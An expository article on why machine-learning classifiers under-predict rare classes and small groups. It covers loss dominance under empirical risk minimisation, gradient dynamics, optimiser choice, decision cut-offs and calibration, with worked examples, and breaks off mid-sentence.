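# Class imbalance and under-represented groups as causes of minority under-prediction in classifiers

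## What it means for a classifier to under-predict a minority

A classifier is a rule that takes the recorded facts about a case and returns a label. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income and credit history and return "will repay" or "will not repay". Developers usually produce the rule by running a learning algorithm that searches for the one that best fits past cases with known labels. When one label is rare, or when one group of people supplies few of the examples, the resulting classifier often assigns the rare or favourable label less often than the data warrant. *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) describes a model trained on Adult, a much-studied set of census records. In those records, 11% of the women earn more than 50,000 dollars a year, but the model predicted such an income for only 6% of them.

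Machine-learning researchers have several explanations for under-prediction, and more than one can be true of the same model. They also use "minority" and "bias" to mean different things, which makes the explanations harder to compare.

### From training examples to a yes or no

*Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, writes a classifier as a function f that turns observed features X into a guess Ŷ about an unknown target Y. For a yes-or-no question, Y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. A loss ℓ assigns a number to each mistake. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Models that output probabilities are usually trained on the log loss instead, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. For a positive case, the log loss is about 0.11 if the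 model gave the positive label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gave 0.1.

Training then comes down to an average. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, a study of automated scoring in school science tests, write the empirical risk of a model over n training examples as

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where x with the subscript i stands for the features of example i, and y for its label. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the practice of choosing the model for which this average is lowest. Every example has the same weight, 1/n, whatever its label and whichever group it comes from.

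Most classifiers compute the probability that a case is positive, then label it positive if that probability is above a cut-off and negative if it is below. If the probabilities are correct and the two kinds of error are equally bad, a cut-off of 0.5 gives the fewest errors. The Python library scikit-learn hard-codes 0.5 as its rule, although scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* describes that rule as a poor fit for most uses. For example, a physician looking for tumours would want a much lower cut-off, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cancers.

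Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model assigns applicants a probability of 0.3, about 30 in every 100 of them turn out positive. Group calibration requires the same agreement within each group. Neither depends on the cut-off for predicting a positive.

### Rare classes, rare groups and rare cells

A hypothetical pool of 10,000 loan applicants has 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, with a base rate (the true share of positives) of 10% in each group. The pool has class imbalance because negatives outnumber positives nine to one, and group imbalance because members of A outnumber members of B by the same ratio. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, stress the difference and call group imbalance "feature imbalance". Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change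 is Hard*, call it "attribute imbalance".

A minority can also be a cell, meaning one combination of group and label. The applicants fall into four cells: 8,100 negatives and 900 positives in A, and 900 negatives and 100 positives in B. The positives in B are 1% of the data, although group B and the positive class each make up 10%. In real data, a cell can be rare even when its group is not. By the proportions in *Mind the GAP* (2024), men appear in 42% of the images in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used to test hair-colour classifiers, and blond people in 15%, but blond men in only 1%. In the science tests that Wang and colleagues studied, pupils still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, but their top-scoring answers were less than 1% of the total. Whether a minority is defined as a group or a cell also affects the choice of remedy, because *Subgroups Matter for Robust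 Bias Mitigation* (2025) points out that reweighting methods can operate on cells, while some model-based methods operate only on groups.

Class rarity and group rarity differ in a deeper way too. Yang and colleagues split the features of a case into core features, which bear on the label, and an attribute a, such as sex. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

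The last factor is the base rate, which lowers the correct probability in both A and B when positives are rare. The middle factor compares the attribute's frequency among positives with its frequency among all cases with the same core features. If the attribute is unrelated to the label, this factor equals 1 however small the group, so group rarity alone does not change the correct probability. Yang and colleagues nonetheless expect a model to be less confident about under-represented attributes. Their formula yields that result only if the attribute is tied to the label; otherwise the lower confidence must come from the difficulty of learning about a group from few examples.

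### Bias in the data and bias from the algorithm

A classifier can disadvantage a group by faithfully copying its training data, but the algorithm can also add unfairness of its own. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) distinguished the two in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, which lists three causes of unfairness. They define prejudice as a statistical dependence between a sensitive feature and the target or the other features. Negative legacy is unfair sampling or labelling. For example, a bank that has refused minority applicants without assessing them has few records of them, and a bank that has turned down people it should have approved has wrong labels. Underestimation occurs when a model has not fully converged because its training set is finite. An algorithm that would be fair with infinite data may then produce decisions more unequal than those in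 the sample.

Kamishima and colleagues illustrate under-prediction with an experiment by Calders and Verwer on the Adult records. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats features as independent within each class, widened the gap to 34 points in its predictions. Leaving sex out of the features reduced it only to 28 points, because other features carry some of the same information. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the widening to a bias towards simple explanations, which most learning algorithms have in some form. An algorithm with this bias drops infrequent, specific patterns when it generalises, and a small group's patterns are often of that kind.

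Cunningham and Delany adopted the term "negative legacy" in 2020 with much the same meaning, covering poor sampling, incorrect labels and past discrimination. They used "underestimation" for the under-prediction of an infrequent outcome for the minority group, which can occur when the classifier underfits, meaning it is too simple to capture the detail in the data. Kamishima and colleagues had pointed to finite data, and Cunningham and Delany added the limited capacity of the model. This definition combines an effect with a suspected cause. It is safer to use "underestimation" only for the effect, since the cause is in dispute.

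The two sources are also hard to tell apart in practice. Group B may be small in the training set because it is small in the population, or because the bank used to turn its members away, and the records look alike in both cases. Cunningham and Delany themselves think that the data, rather than the algorithm, are the root of the problem in most cases. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, also treat biases in the data as key drivers of discrimination, but they find that under-representation of vulnerable groups does less harm than people usually suppose, while biased labels combined with proxies (features that stand in for group membership) can do far more.

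### Measuring the shortfall

Cunningham and Delany's underestimation score divides the share of a group that the classifier labels positive by the share that is positive:

$$\mathrm{US}_B=\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1\mid B)}{P(Y=1\mid B)}=\frac{TP+FP}{TP+FN}$$

TP, FP and FN are the group's true positives, false positives and false negatives. A score below 1 means under-prediction. The same ratio over all cases gives a score for the whole class.

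Disparate impact is an older measure with a different denominator. It divides the minority group's predicted positive rate by the majority group's, and by a common convention, the 80% rule, a ratio under 0.8 is treated as a sign of unfairness. The two measures can differ sharply. A classifier that reproduced the Adult labels perfectly would have an underestimation score of 1.0 for women, but a disparate impact of 11/30, or 0.37. An underestimation score of 1 shows only that the classifier has not reduced the group's share of positives below that in the labels, so Blanzeisky and Cunningham warn that it does not show the classifier to be free of bias against the group.

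Recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive. Unlike the underestimation score, it does not count false positives. For example, group B has 100 actual positives among its 1,000 applicants. If one classifier labels 60 of the group's members positive, 50 of them correctly, its recall is 50%. If another labels 100 positive, 60 of them correctly, its recall is 60%.

| Group B | Labels 60 positive | Labels 100 positive |
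|---|---|---|
| True positives | 50 | 60 |
| False positives | 10 | 40 |
| False negatives | 50 | 40 |
| Underestimation score | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Total errors | 60 | 80 |

The classifier with the perfect score makes more mistakes. It refuses 40 applicants who deserved approval and approves 40 who did not, and these errors cancel in the ratio. Approving 100 members of B at random would also score 1.0, with an expected recall of 0.10. Cunningham and Delany accept this and treat bias, as they define it, as independent of accuracy.

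The choice of cases also affects the score. A model that has memorised the labels in its training set scores 1.0 on that set, so only cases held back from training can reveal a shortfall.

Published scores for Adult vary a good deal. *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2023), which focuses on decision trees, reports under-prediction of 25% for women and 17% for men, or scores of 0.75 and 0.83. *Using Pareto simulated annealing to address algorithmic bias in machine learning* (Blanzeisky and Cunningham, 2022) reports a score of 0.28 for the protected group with logistic regression. It is hard to attribute such different scores on the same data set to negative legacy alone. The 2022 paper also shows why a ratio for each group is useful. Kamishima and colleagues had proposed a single index that measures the distance between the actual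 and predicted distributions over all cells, where 0 is a perfect match. The index was 0.09 for Adult and 0.08 for a data set on reoffending, although the protected groups' scores were 0.28 and 0.65.

Another common standard of fairness, equalised odds, requires the same recall and the same false positive rate in every group. Blanzeisky (2024), in the dissertation *Underestimation Bias in Machine Learning*, finds that this standard and the underestimation score are related but can come apart, because the score is less tied to accuracy. A little algebra shows how. For a group with base rate p,

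$$\mathrm{US}=\text{recall}+\text{false positive rate}\times\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The classifier that labels 100 members of group B positive has a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 40/900. Its score is 1.0 because it finds 60 of the group's 100 actual positives and adds 40 false positives. In a group with a base rate of 30%, the same recall and false positive rate would give a score of about 0.70. The classifier would then satisfy equalised odds exactly while under-predicting that group by about 30% and group B not at all.

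Blanzeisky notes that group calibration and the underestimation score both require predictions to reflect what occurs in the data, but that calibration applies to the probabilities, while the score applies only to the final labels. If 10% of group B were positive, a model that gave every member a probability of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated for the group. At a cut-off of 0.5, it would label nobody positive, and its underestimation score would be 0.

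Bias amplification occurs when predictions are more skewed between groups than the labels are. Wang and colleagues measure it by subtracting the gap in the labels from the gap in the predictions. They also show that, within a group, the predicted positive rate minus the true one equals false positives minus false negatives, each as a share of the group. For the classifier that labels 60 of group B positive, that is 1% minus 5%, a drop of four percentage points. If it labels exactly 10% of group A positive, the gap between the groups grows from zero in the labels to 0.04 in the predictions. On five real test questions, Wang and colleagues measured amplification of 0.007 to 0.016, which widened the existing gap in top scores by 3.4% to 9.0%.

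Other formulas for amplification can give different results. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, use one that determines the direction of the bias from the association between group and label in the data. The 10,000 applicants show no such association, so the formula gives exactly zero for them. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, identify this kind of failure on balanced data as a limitation of some existing measures. Every measure of the gap also misses under-prediction that two groups share. If the predicted rate fell from 10% to 6% in both A and B, amplification would be zero even though both groups scored 0.60.

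### Four accounts of the cause

On the loss account, majority examples make up most of the average loss that ERM minimises, so training produces a model that fits them and gives minority positives too low a probability. On the cut-off account, the probabilities may be correct, but the classifier misses positives whose probability is below 0.5. On the simplicity account, the model has too little capacity, so it learns the strong patterns of the majority and loses the fainter ones of the minority. On the memorisation account, the model has enough capacity to fit every training example exactly, so it can memorise the few minority cases without learning anything that generalises to new ones.

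## The view that the majority dominates the training loss

Under ERM, a group that supplies 1% of the examples has only 1% of the weight in the average loss. On this view, that alone can make a classifier under-predict the group, because the group has little influence until late in training. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) write in *When majority rules, minority loses* that, as practitioners know well, training often amplifies the imbalance in the data, because models align with the majority first and start to capture the minority's features only later.

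### How group size enters the gradient

Suppose the n training examples fall into groups, with n with the subscript g examples in group g. The empirical risk is then a weighted sum of the average losses within each group:

$$\hat{R}(f)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat{R}_g(f),\qquad \hat{R}_g(f)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Neural networks, and many simpler classifiers, learn by gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each of the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training can adjust. Each step moves the parameters a short way against the gradient. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the same weights reappear in every step:

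$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\nabla\hat{R}_g(\theta_t)$$

Here η is the step size. The groups can be classes, groups of people or cells. Among the 10,000 loan applicants, for example, the positives in group B have a weight of only 0.01.

A model with one parameter shows the effect of the weights. It gives every applicant the same probability p of being positive. With the log loss, each applicant contributes p minus y to the slope, measured on the log-odds scale. If training starts at p = 0.5, the negatives contribute 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the positives contribute 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05. The total slope is positive, so training lowers p until the two contributions cancel at p = 0.1, where each has a size of 0.09. The model is then calibrated, but it labels nobody positive at a cut-off of 0.5.

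By then, the majority also no longer dominates the loss. At p = 0.1, the positives account for 0.230 of an average loss of 0.325, or 71%, although they are 10% of the applicants. The majority always has the larger weight, but it dominates the loss only while the model is still getting many majority cases wrong.

### The early fall in minority recall

By 1993, Anand, Mehrotra and colleagues had observed in *An improved algorithm for neural network classification of imbalanced training sets* that the minority class had a smaller gradient than the majority class. They proposed moving the parameters in the direction that bisects the angle between the two class gradients, so that the majority class no longer determined the direction. They reported that this made training faster.

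Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) named the "minority initial drop" and developed a theory of it in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*. In one of their experiments, the majority outnumbered the minority 60 to 1. Within the first epoch (one full pass over the training data), recall rose to 100% for the majority class and fell to zero for the minority class.

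The reason lies in how one step affects each class. Write g with the subscript "min" or "maj" for a class's gradient, with its weight included. To a first approximation, a step of size η changes the minority's loss by

$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_{\min}\rVert^2+g_{\min}\cdot g_{\text{maj}}\right)=-\eta\,\lVert g_{\min}\rVert^2\,(1+C\cos\alpha)$$

where C is the length of the majority's gradient divided by the length of the minority's, and α is the angle between them. The minority's loss falls only if 1 + C cos α is positive. If the two gradients are equally long, this holds at any angle short of 180 degrees. Early in training, however, C is roughly the imbalance ratio. At 60 to 1, the minority's loss rises as soon as the angle exceeds about 91 degrees, so even a slight conflict between the classes is enough. In the one-parameter loan model the conflict is total, because the positives pull p up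 and the negatives pull it down.

Francazi and colleagues tested the explanation by rescaling each class's gradient to the same length before every step, and the early drop disappeared. Within about 200 epochs, the rescaled method passed the best performance that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500. Since the training data were identical, this is good evidence that the difference in gradient length causes the drop.

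The same correction failed with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method most developers use, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. At 60 to 1, a batch of 122 examples contains about two from the minority. The direction of a gradient averaged over two examples is much less reliable than that of one averaged over 120. If individual gradients vary equally in both classes, the noise is about 7.7 times as large. Rescaling corrects the length of the minority's gradient but leaves its direction noisy. The drop disappeared in the SGD experiments when Francazi and colleagues put equal numbers of each class in every batch.

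Their analysis also narrows the claim that the majority dominates the loss, because learning depends on C, and C tracks the imbalance ratio only at the start of training. A harder class's gradient can stay large for longer, which has the same effect as having more examples. Weights based only on the number of examples are therefore appropriate early in training but may not be later.

### A model that ignores the minority

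Bachoc and colleagues study the outcome of training as well as its individual steps. They split the total loss into two parts, L = L₁ + L₀. L₁ is the sum of the losses on majority examples and L₀ the sum on minority examples, each divided by the total number of examples n, so each term already reflects its group's share of the data. The learning algorithm uses only L, so it doesn't need a record of which examples belong to the minority.

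They call a model "stereotypical" if its parameters are at a critical point of L₁, where the majority's gradient is zero. Such a model has finished learning the majority as if the minority did not exist. A "representative" model is at a critical point of the full loss L. Their main theorem shows that, if the minority's part of the loss is small enough, the two kinds of model come in pairs, and the distance between the members of a pair satisfies

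$$\lVert\hat\theta_1-\hat\theta\rVert\le\frac{4\tau}{\mu}$$

Here τ is an upper limit on the gradient and curvature of L₀, and μ is a lower limit on the curvature of L₁ near its critical points. (Bachoc and colleagues write δ for μ.) At the stereotypical model, the majority loss L₁ has zero gradient and the minority loss L₀ has a gradient of at most τ. As the parameters move away, the gradient of L₁ opposes the move and grows by about μ per unit of distance, so the two gradients balance at a distance of order τ/μ.

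For linear regression, Bachoc and colleagues trace this ratio to two causes. The gap between the models shrinks when the minority has few examples and when its features vary little compared with the majority's. Even when their parameters are close, the two models can treat the minority differently, because the small difference between them is everything the minority added to the model.

They then define the majority-training zone as the region of parameter space where a step that lowers L also lowers L₁. A step can lower L while raising L₁ only if the minority's gradient opposes the majority's and is at least as long. Since the minority's gradient is never longer than τ, the majority's gradient at such points must also be no longer than τ, which places them all within 2τ/μ of a stereotypical model. Training lowers L₀ in this small exceptional region and lowers L₁ almost everywhere else.

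In the rest of the space, both groups' losses fall together wherever their gradients agree. However, Bachoc and colleagues also show that, for linear regression, the region where training fails to lower L₀ can be large, and that it grows with the distance between the best parameters for the full data and those for the minority alone. The harm therefore depends on how different the groups are as well as on how many examples each has.

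Their one-dimensional example makes the geometry concrete. The model has a single parameter x, and the losses are

$$L_1=\frac{x^2}{2},\qquad L_0=\frac{\delta\,(x-c)^2}{2}$$

The majority's loss is lowest at x = 0 and the minority's at x = c, and δ is the minority's relative weight. With δ = 0.01 and c = 1, the full loss is lowest at x = 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Training starts at x = −2 with a step size of 0.01, and each step multiplies the distance to 0.0099 by 0.9899. To reach the stereotypical value of 0, x must shrink that distance by a factor of 203, which takes ln 203 / (−ln 0.9899), or about 523 steps. Covering 99% of the remaining distance takes another 454 steps, so nearly half of the training time moves x by less than 0.01.

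Between 0 and 0.0099, each step raises the majority's loss and lowers the minority's. Between 0.0099 and 1, an interval 100 times as long, each step lowers the majority's loss and raises the minority's.

Part of the example fits the loss account less well. As the parameter moves from −2 to 0, the minority's loss falls by 89%, because both groups' best values lie in the same direction. The last 454 steps reduce the minority's remaining loss by only about 2%. The minority's best value is 1, and training never brings the model near it. When both groups must share one parameter, the lasting harm comes from the compromise between them, and the delay adds very little. Delay matters more in a model flexible enough to fit both groups, as deep neural networks usually are.

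### How long the minority takes to catch up

Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay in such networks. They took the trucks and automobiles from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, and kept only 3% of the automobiles. They trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters, on the majority's loss alone to obtain a stereotypical model, then continued training on the full loss. Over 30 runs, the network took an average of 469 epochs to converge to the corresponding representative model, although the distance between the two models was only 0.6% of the overall size of the parameters.

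That figure is close to a worst case, because training does not normally start from a stereotypical model. In a related comparison on the same images, a network with random initial parameters took about 100 epochs to reach 99% accuracy overall and about 140 to reach 99% on the minority. A network that started from the stereotypical model took about 600 epochs.

From the full CIFAR-10 set, which has ten classes of 5,000 training images each, they removed images from one class and left the other nine unchanged. They recorded how long a network took to reach 90% accuracy overall, and how much longer it took to reach 90% on the rare class. The "catch-up overcost" is the extra time divided by the initial time. If a network reached 90% overall after 20 epochs, an overcost of 292% would mean it reached 90% on the rare class after about 78. The overcosts for ResNet-18 were as follows (AdamW is a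 widely used alternative to plain SGD).

| Images kept in the rare class | Share of all training images | Overcost with SGD | Overcost with AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (1% level) | 0.11% | 292% | 465% |
| 500 (10% level) | 1.1% | 164% | 342% |
| 1,500 (30% level) | 3.2% | 113% | 209% |

With SGD, the delay vanished when the rare class kept 4,000 images. Larger networks tended to have shorter delays. At the 1% level, the overcost ranged from 450% for the smallest network (about half a million parameters) to 145% for the largest (42 million). The figures also depend heavily on the accuracy threshold. At 99% instead of 90%, the overcosts for ResNet-18 with SGD were only 61%, 49% and 31%.

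On the Adult census records, Bachoc and colleagues defined the minority as high-income women, who made up 3% of the training set, and measured an overcost of 416% for TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. Every case in this minority is positive, so accuracy on it equals recall. In a set of satellite photographs where bluish images also made up about 3%, the overcost was only 45%, so a minority's share of the data does not determine the delay by itself.

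All these thresholds refer to accuracy on the training examples, so they measure how long a network takes to fit the minority cases it has seen. Its accuracy on new minority cases may differ.

A developer who watches only the average loss can miss the delay. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that in a two-class problem with a 99 to 1 split, slow progress on the rare class may have little effect on the average. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) makes a similar point about "minority collapse", a state in which a network can no longer tell its rare classes apart. Most training errors then occur in those classes, but the total training error is very small because the classes contain so few examples.

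### Why the optimiser matters

Text is different because rare words together make up much of it, so slow learning of these words noticeably raises the average loss. Kunstner and colleagues used this effect to study how the delay depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps.

They begin with a deliberately simple model in which each class k has its own parameter, a loss of half the square of that parameter, and a weight π equal to its share of the data. After t steps of gradient descent with step size α, the parameter is

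$$w_k^{(t)}=(1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)}$$

With α = 1, a class that makes up 99% of the data loses 99% of its error in a single step. A class that makes up 1% needs 459 steps for the same reduction, and one that makes up 0.1% needs about 4,600. A larger step size would help the rare class but soon make the common class's parameter overshoot. The classes share no parameters and so don't conflict, which means the delay comes only from the rare class's small weight.

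Sign descent avoids this problem. It moves each parameter by a fixed amount and uses the gradient only for the direction, so the update does not depend on π. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, behaves similarly because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient.

Kunstner and colleagues then trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on text from Wikipedia. They sorted words by frequency into groups that each covered about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on every group. To check that rarity caused this, rather than some other property of language, they altered MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ten classes of about 5,000 images each. They added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, so that common and rare classes each supplied half the data. Gradient descent made almost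 no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves. Both methods used the whole data set at every step, so random batches that left out rare classes could not have caused the difference.

Kunstner and colleagues also describe a case where imbalance does no harm. If all the examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they share almost no features, the model learns each one separately and at the same speed, whatever its class. The majority's advantage therefore depends on shared features, which let thousands of majority examples push the same parameters in the same direction.

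*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) extends the geometric theory to data where the minority is unknown. It assumes only a limit, ψ, on how strongly a minority could influence the model. This limit depends roughly on the minority's share of the data and on how sharply its gradients can change. The paper defines a minority-aware zone, where the majority's loss rises to the minority's benefit under at least one way of dividing the data within that limit. Outside the zone, no step raises the majority's loss under any permitted division. For gradient descent, the model enters the zone once the total gradient is shorter than the longest gradient a permitted minority could have.

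Gradient descent can take a long time to get there because it slows down as the gradient shrinks. The loss falls at a rate equal to the square of the gradient's length. Before entry, that length is at least ψ times a constant, so the upper limit on the waiting time grows as 1/ψ². Under sign descent, the parameters move at a constant speed, so the loss falls in proportion to the gradient's size and the limit grows only as 1/ψ. If the minority's pull is ten times weaker, the limit rises a hundredfold for gradient descent but tenfold for sign descent. Spectral descent, an idealised version of the optimiser Muon, takes equally large steps along all the independent directions in which the gradient changes a matrix of parameters, and its limit also grows as 1/ψ. Newton's method, which uses the full curvature of the loss and is impractical for large networks, has a limit that grows only as the logarithm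 of 1/ψ.

These are upper limits, and Lezane and colleagues warn that comparing them does not prove that one optimiser always enters the zone earlier on the same problem. They therefore measured entry times directly on two linear regression problems. As ψ fell, the ratio of gradient descent's entry time to sign descent's grew as ψ to the power −0.90 on one data set and −0.37 on the other. Making the minority ten times weaker thus multiplied the ratio by about 7.9 on the first and 2.3 on the second. The ratio rose on both, as predicted, but by quite different amounts. Entering the zone also need not mean that the model has begun to learn the minority that a developer cares about.

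In their test on forest records, the task was to separate one type of pine from all other cover. The two classes were balanced, but aspen, at 1.6% of the data, formed a hidden minority inside the "other" class. Averaged over training, accuracy on aspen was 63.9% with AdamW and 51.4% with SGD. For the majority, the figures were 91.0% and 88.3%, a much smaller difference. They also repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a reduced class of cars and averaged accuracy over the first 30 iterations:

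| Optimiser | Rare class | Other classes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 86.0% | 92.9% | 6.9 |
| AdamW | 91.8% | 95.5% | 3.6 |
| Muon | 96.5% | 98.4% | 1.9 |

These gains are compatible with the earlier finding that AdamW had a larger catch-up overcost than SGD. The overcost divides the delay by the time needed to reach the threshold overall, and AdamW often reached that threshold sooner. An optimiser can therefore shorten the wait for the minority and still have a higher overcost if it speeds up the majority even more. For under-prediction after a fixed amount of training, minority accuracy at that point matters more than the overcost.

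The contrast was sharpest in language modelling. Lezane and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and tracked its loss on the rarest 5% of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model predicts. With SGD, this loss rose throughout the 2,000 iterations while the loss on common tokens fell. With AdamW and Muon, the loss on rare tokens also rose at first, but then fell.

### Slow learning and lasting neglect

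One objection is that the majority's dominance may only delay learning of the minority. As a network fits the majority, the majority's gradient shrinks and the minority's influence grows. Francazi and colleagues themselves find that the effect of imbalance fades over time. In the CIFAR-10 test by Lezane and colleagues, accuracy on both the rare class and the others passed 99% after about 40 iterations. If every network eventually learns the minority as well as the majority, dominance of the loss explains only a temporary shortfall, and something else must explain why trained classifiers still under-predict the minority.

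One reply is that developers may stop training before the minority has caught up. Bachoc and colleagues illustrate this on the Adult records with XGBoost, which builds a classifier by adding decision trees one after another. At the first checkpoint, the model had an overall test accuracy of 86.8% and recognised 52.6% of the high-income women in the test set. At the next, overall accuracy was the same to two decimal places, but the model recognised 60.0% of those women. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had no reason to continue training.

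Further training did not help, however. By the last checkpoint, the model recognised 85% of the high-income women in its training data, up from 55% at the start, but its recall for those in the test set had stayed near 60% since the second checkpoint. Overall test accuracy had slipped to 85.8%. Bachoc and colleagues say the minority's late catch-up is visible in both training and test results, but after the second checkpoint their figures show it only in training. They advise training larger networks for longer, though they warn about misleading correlations in very flexible models. This advice therefore needs support from test data.

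The second reply is that a class learned late is learned poorly. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained neural networks with Adam on 30 imbalanced two-class data sets and tracked each class separately. Accuracy on the majority reached at least 99% within three epochs. On most of the data sets, minority recall fell to zero in the same period, then recovered and eventually reached 100% on the training data. On the test data, minority recall was generally lower than accuracy on the majority. Mustapha and colleagues conclude that the networks had overfitted the minority, fitting the particular training cases without learning patterns that carry over to new ones. On three balanced data sets used for comparison, the networks learned both classes at about the same speed.

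Some imbalanced data sets did not follow this pattern. In a data set on computer intrusions, with 110 majority cases for each minority case, the network learned both classes equally fast and generalised well because the classes were far apart. In a protein data set that was just as imbalanced but had about 1,290 minority examples, the network learned the minority more slowly but without the early collapse. By contrast, a bacterial data set with a ratio of only 36 to 1 but just seven minority examples showed the collapse. The absolute number of minority cases and the overlap between the classes therefore matter as well as the ratio.

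These exceptions also weaken the argument that late learning causes the overfitting. A network with seven minority examples would probably generalise badly from them no matter when it learned them, so the delay and the poor test results may both come from having too few examples. Memorisation by large models is a separate explanation for the shortfall and does not require the minority to be learned late.

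The rescaling experiment by Francazi and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the order of learning, because it used the same examples throughout. Removing the early drop improved performance on both the training set and a balanced test set. They cite a 2021 argument by Ye and colleagues that the early drop itself leads to overfitting, which would explain the improvement. But they note that rescaling also changes where training can stop. Ordinary gradient descent stops only when the two classes' gradients cancel, whereas the rescaled method can stop wherever they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. The better test results could come from removing the early drop or from the change in stopping points. Separating the two would require an experiment that changes the order of learning but not the final balance between the classes.

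## The view that the cut-off, and not the training, causes the shortfall

The one-parameter loan model finished training with the correct probability for every applicant, 0.1, but labelled nobody positive because 0.1 is below the 0.5 cut-off. According to the cut-off view, much under-prediction happens the same way, with correct probabilities that rarely exceed 0.5.

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025) argue in *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class* that the cut-off, not the training, causes the shortfall. They cite a simulation in which about 0.22% of cases were positive on average and none of a million cases had a true probability above 0.06. A classifier that gave every case its true probability would have a recall of zero at a cut-off of 0.5. They therefore doubt a much-cited 2002 finding by Japkowicz and Stephen that decision trees "neglect" the minority. Japkowicz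 and Stephen judged the trees by their predicted labels and did not state a cut-off, so Phelps and colleagues assume they used the conventional one.

They make a similar complaint about a 2014 study in which Wallace and Dahabreh called the probabilities that models assign to minority cases unreliable. The evidence was largely that those probabilities were small, which does not show that they were too small. If every applicant has a true probability of 0.1, a perfect model predicts 0.1 for all of them, including those who turn out positive. Anyone who examines only the positive cases will then think the model is badly wrong.

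A classifier can fail to predict a rare class at all, even when that class looks quite different from the common one. Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, give an example with one feature and a rare class that makes up 1% of cases. The feature follows a standard normal distribution in the rare class and a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, in the common class. The most accurate possible classifier labels nothing as rare until the two centres are about 8.7 standard deviations of the rare class apart. At smaller distances, cases from the common class's tail outnumber rare cases even near the rare class's centre.

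### The average probability in logistic regression

For logistic regression, a short calculation shows that training gets the average probability right. The model writes the log-odds of a positive as a weighted sum of the features:

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_{i1}+\dots+\beta_kx_{ik})}}$$

The slope of the total log loss with respect to the coefficient of feature r is the sum of (p − y) times that feature over all the training cases. At the minimum every slope is zero:

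$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)\,x_{ir}=0$$

Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021) point out in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* that, because the "feature" for the intercept β₀ equals 1 for every case, the predicted probabilities must add up to the number of actual positives. Their average therefore equals the base rate in the training data.

The same holds within a group if the model includes a group indicator, a feature equal to 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. Its equation is

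$$\sum_{i\in B}p_i=\sum_{i\in B}y_i$$

In an unpenalised logistic regression with an indicator for group B, only members of B appear in the equation that determines the indicator's coefficient. Once training has converged, the majority's share of the loss therefore has no effect on the average predicted probability in B, however small B is. Puhr and colleagues give an example with 100 people who lack a risk factor, 5 of whom have the event, and 5 people who have the factor, 1 of whom has the event. Logistic regression assigns the two groups probabilities of 5% and 20%, which match their observed shares. At a cut-off of 0.5, the model predicts no events in either group.

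The result requires that training puts no penalty on the intercept or the indicator. Suppose a developer adds λ/2 times the square of the indicator's coefficient to the total loss, to keep that coefficient small. The equation for group B becomes

$$\sum_{i\in B}p_i=\sum_{i\in B}y_i-\lambda\beta_B$$

If members of B are more likely to be positive than otherwise similar members of A, β_B is above zero and the predicted probabilities for B are too low on average. If they are less likely to be positive, the predicted probabilities are too high.

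A correct average is also weaker than calibration, which requires agreement at every level of predicted probability. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, show that ordinary ERM tends to deliver the stronger property too. They define a group's calibration gap as the average absolute difference between the predicted probability and the frequency of positives among group members who receive that prediction. For a model f and a group a, they prove that

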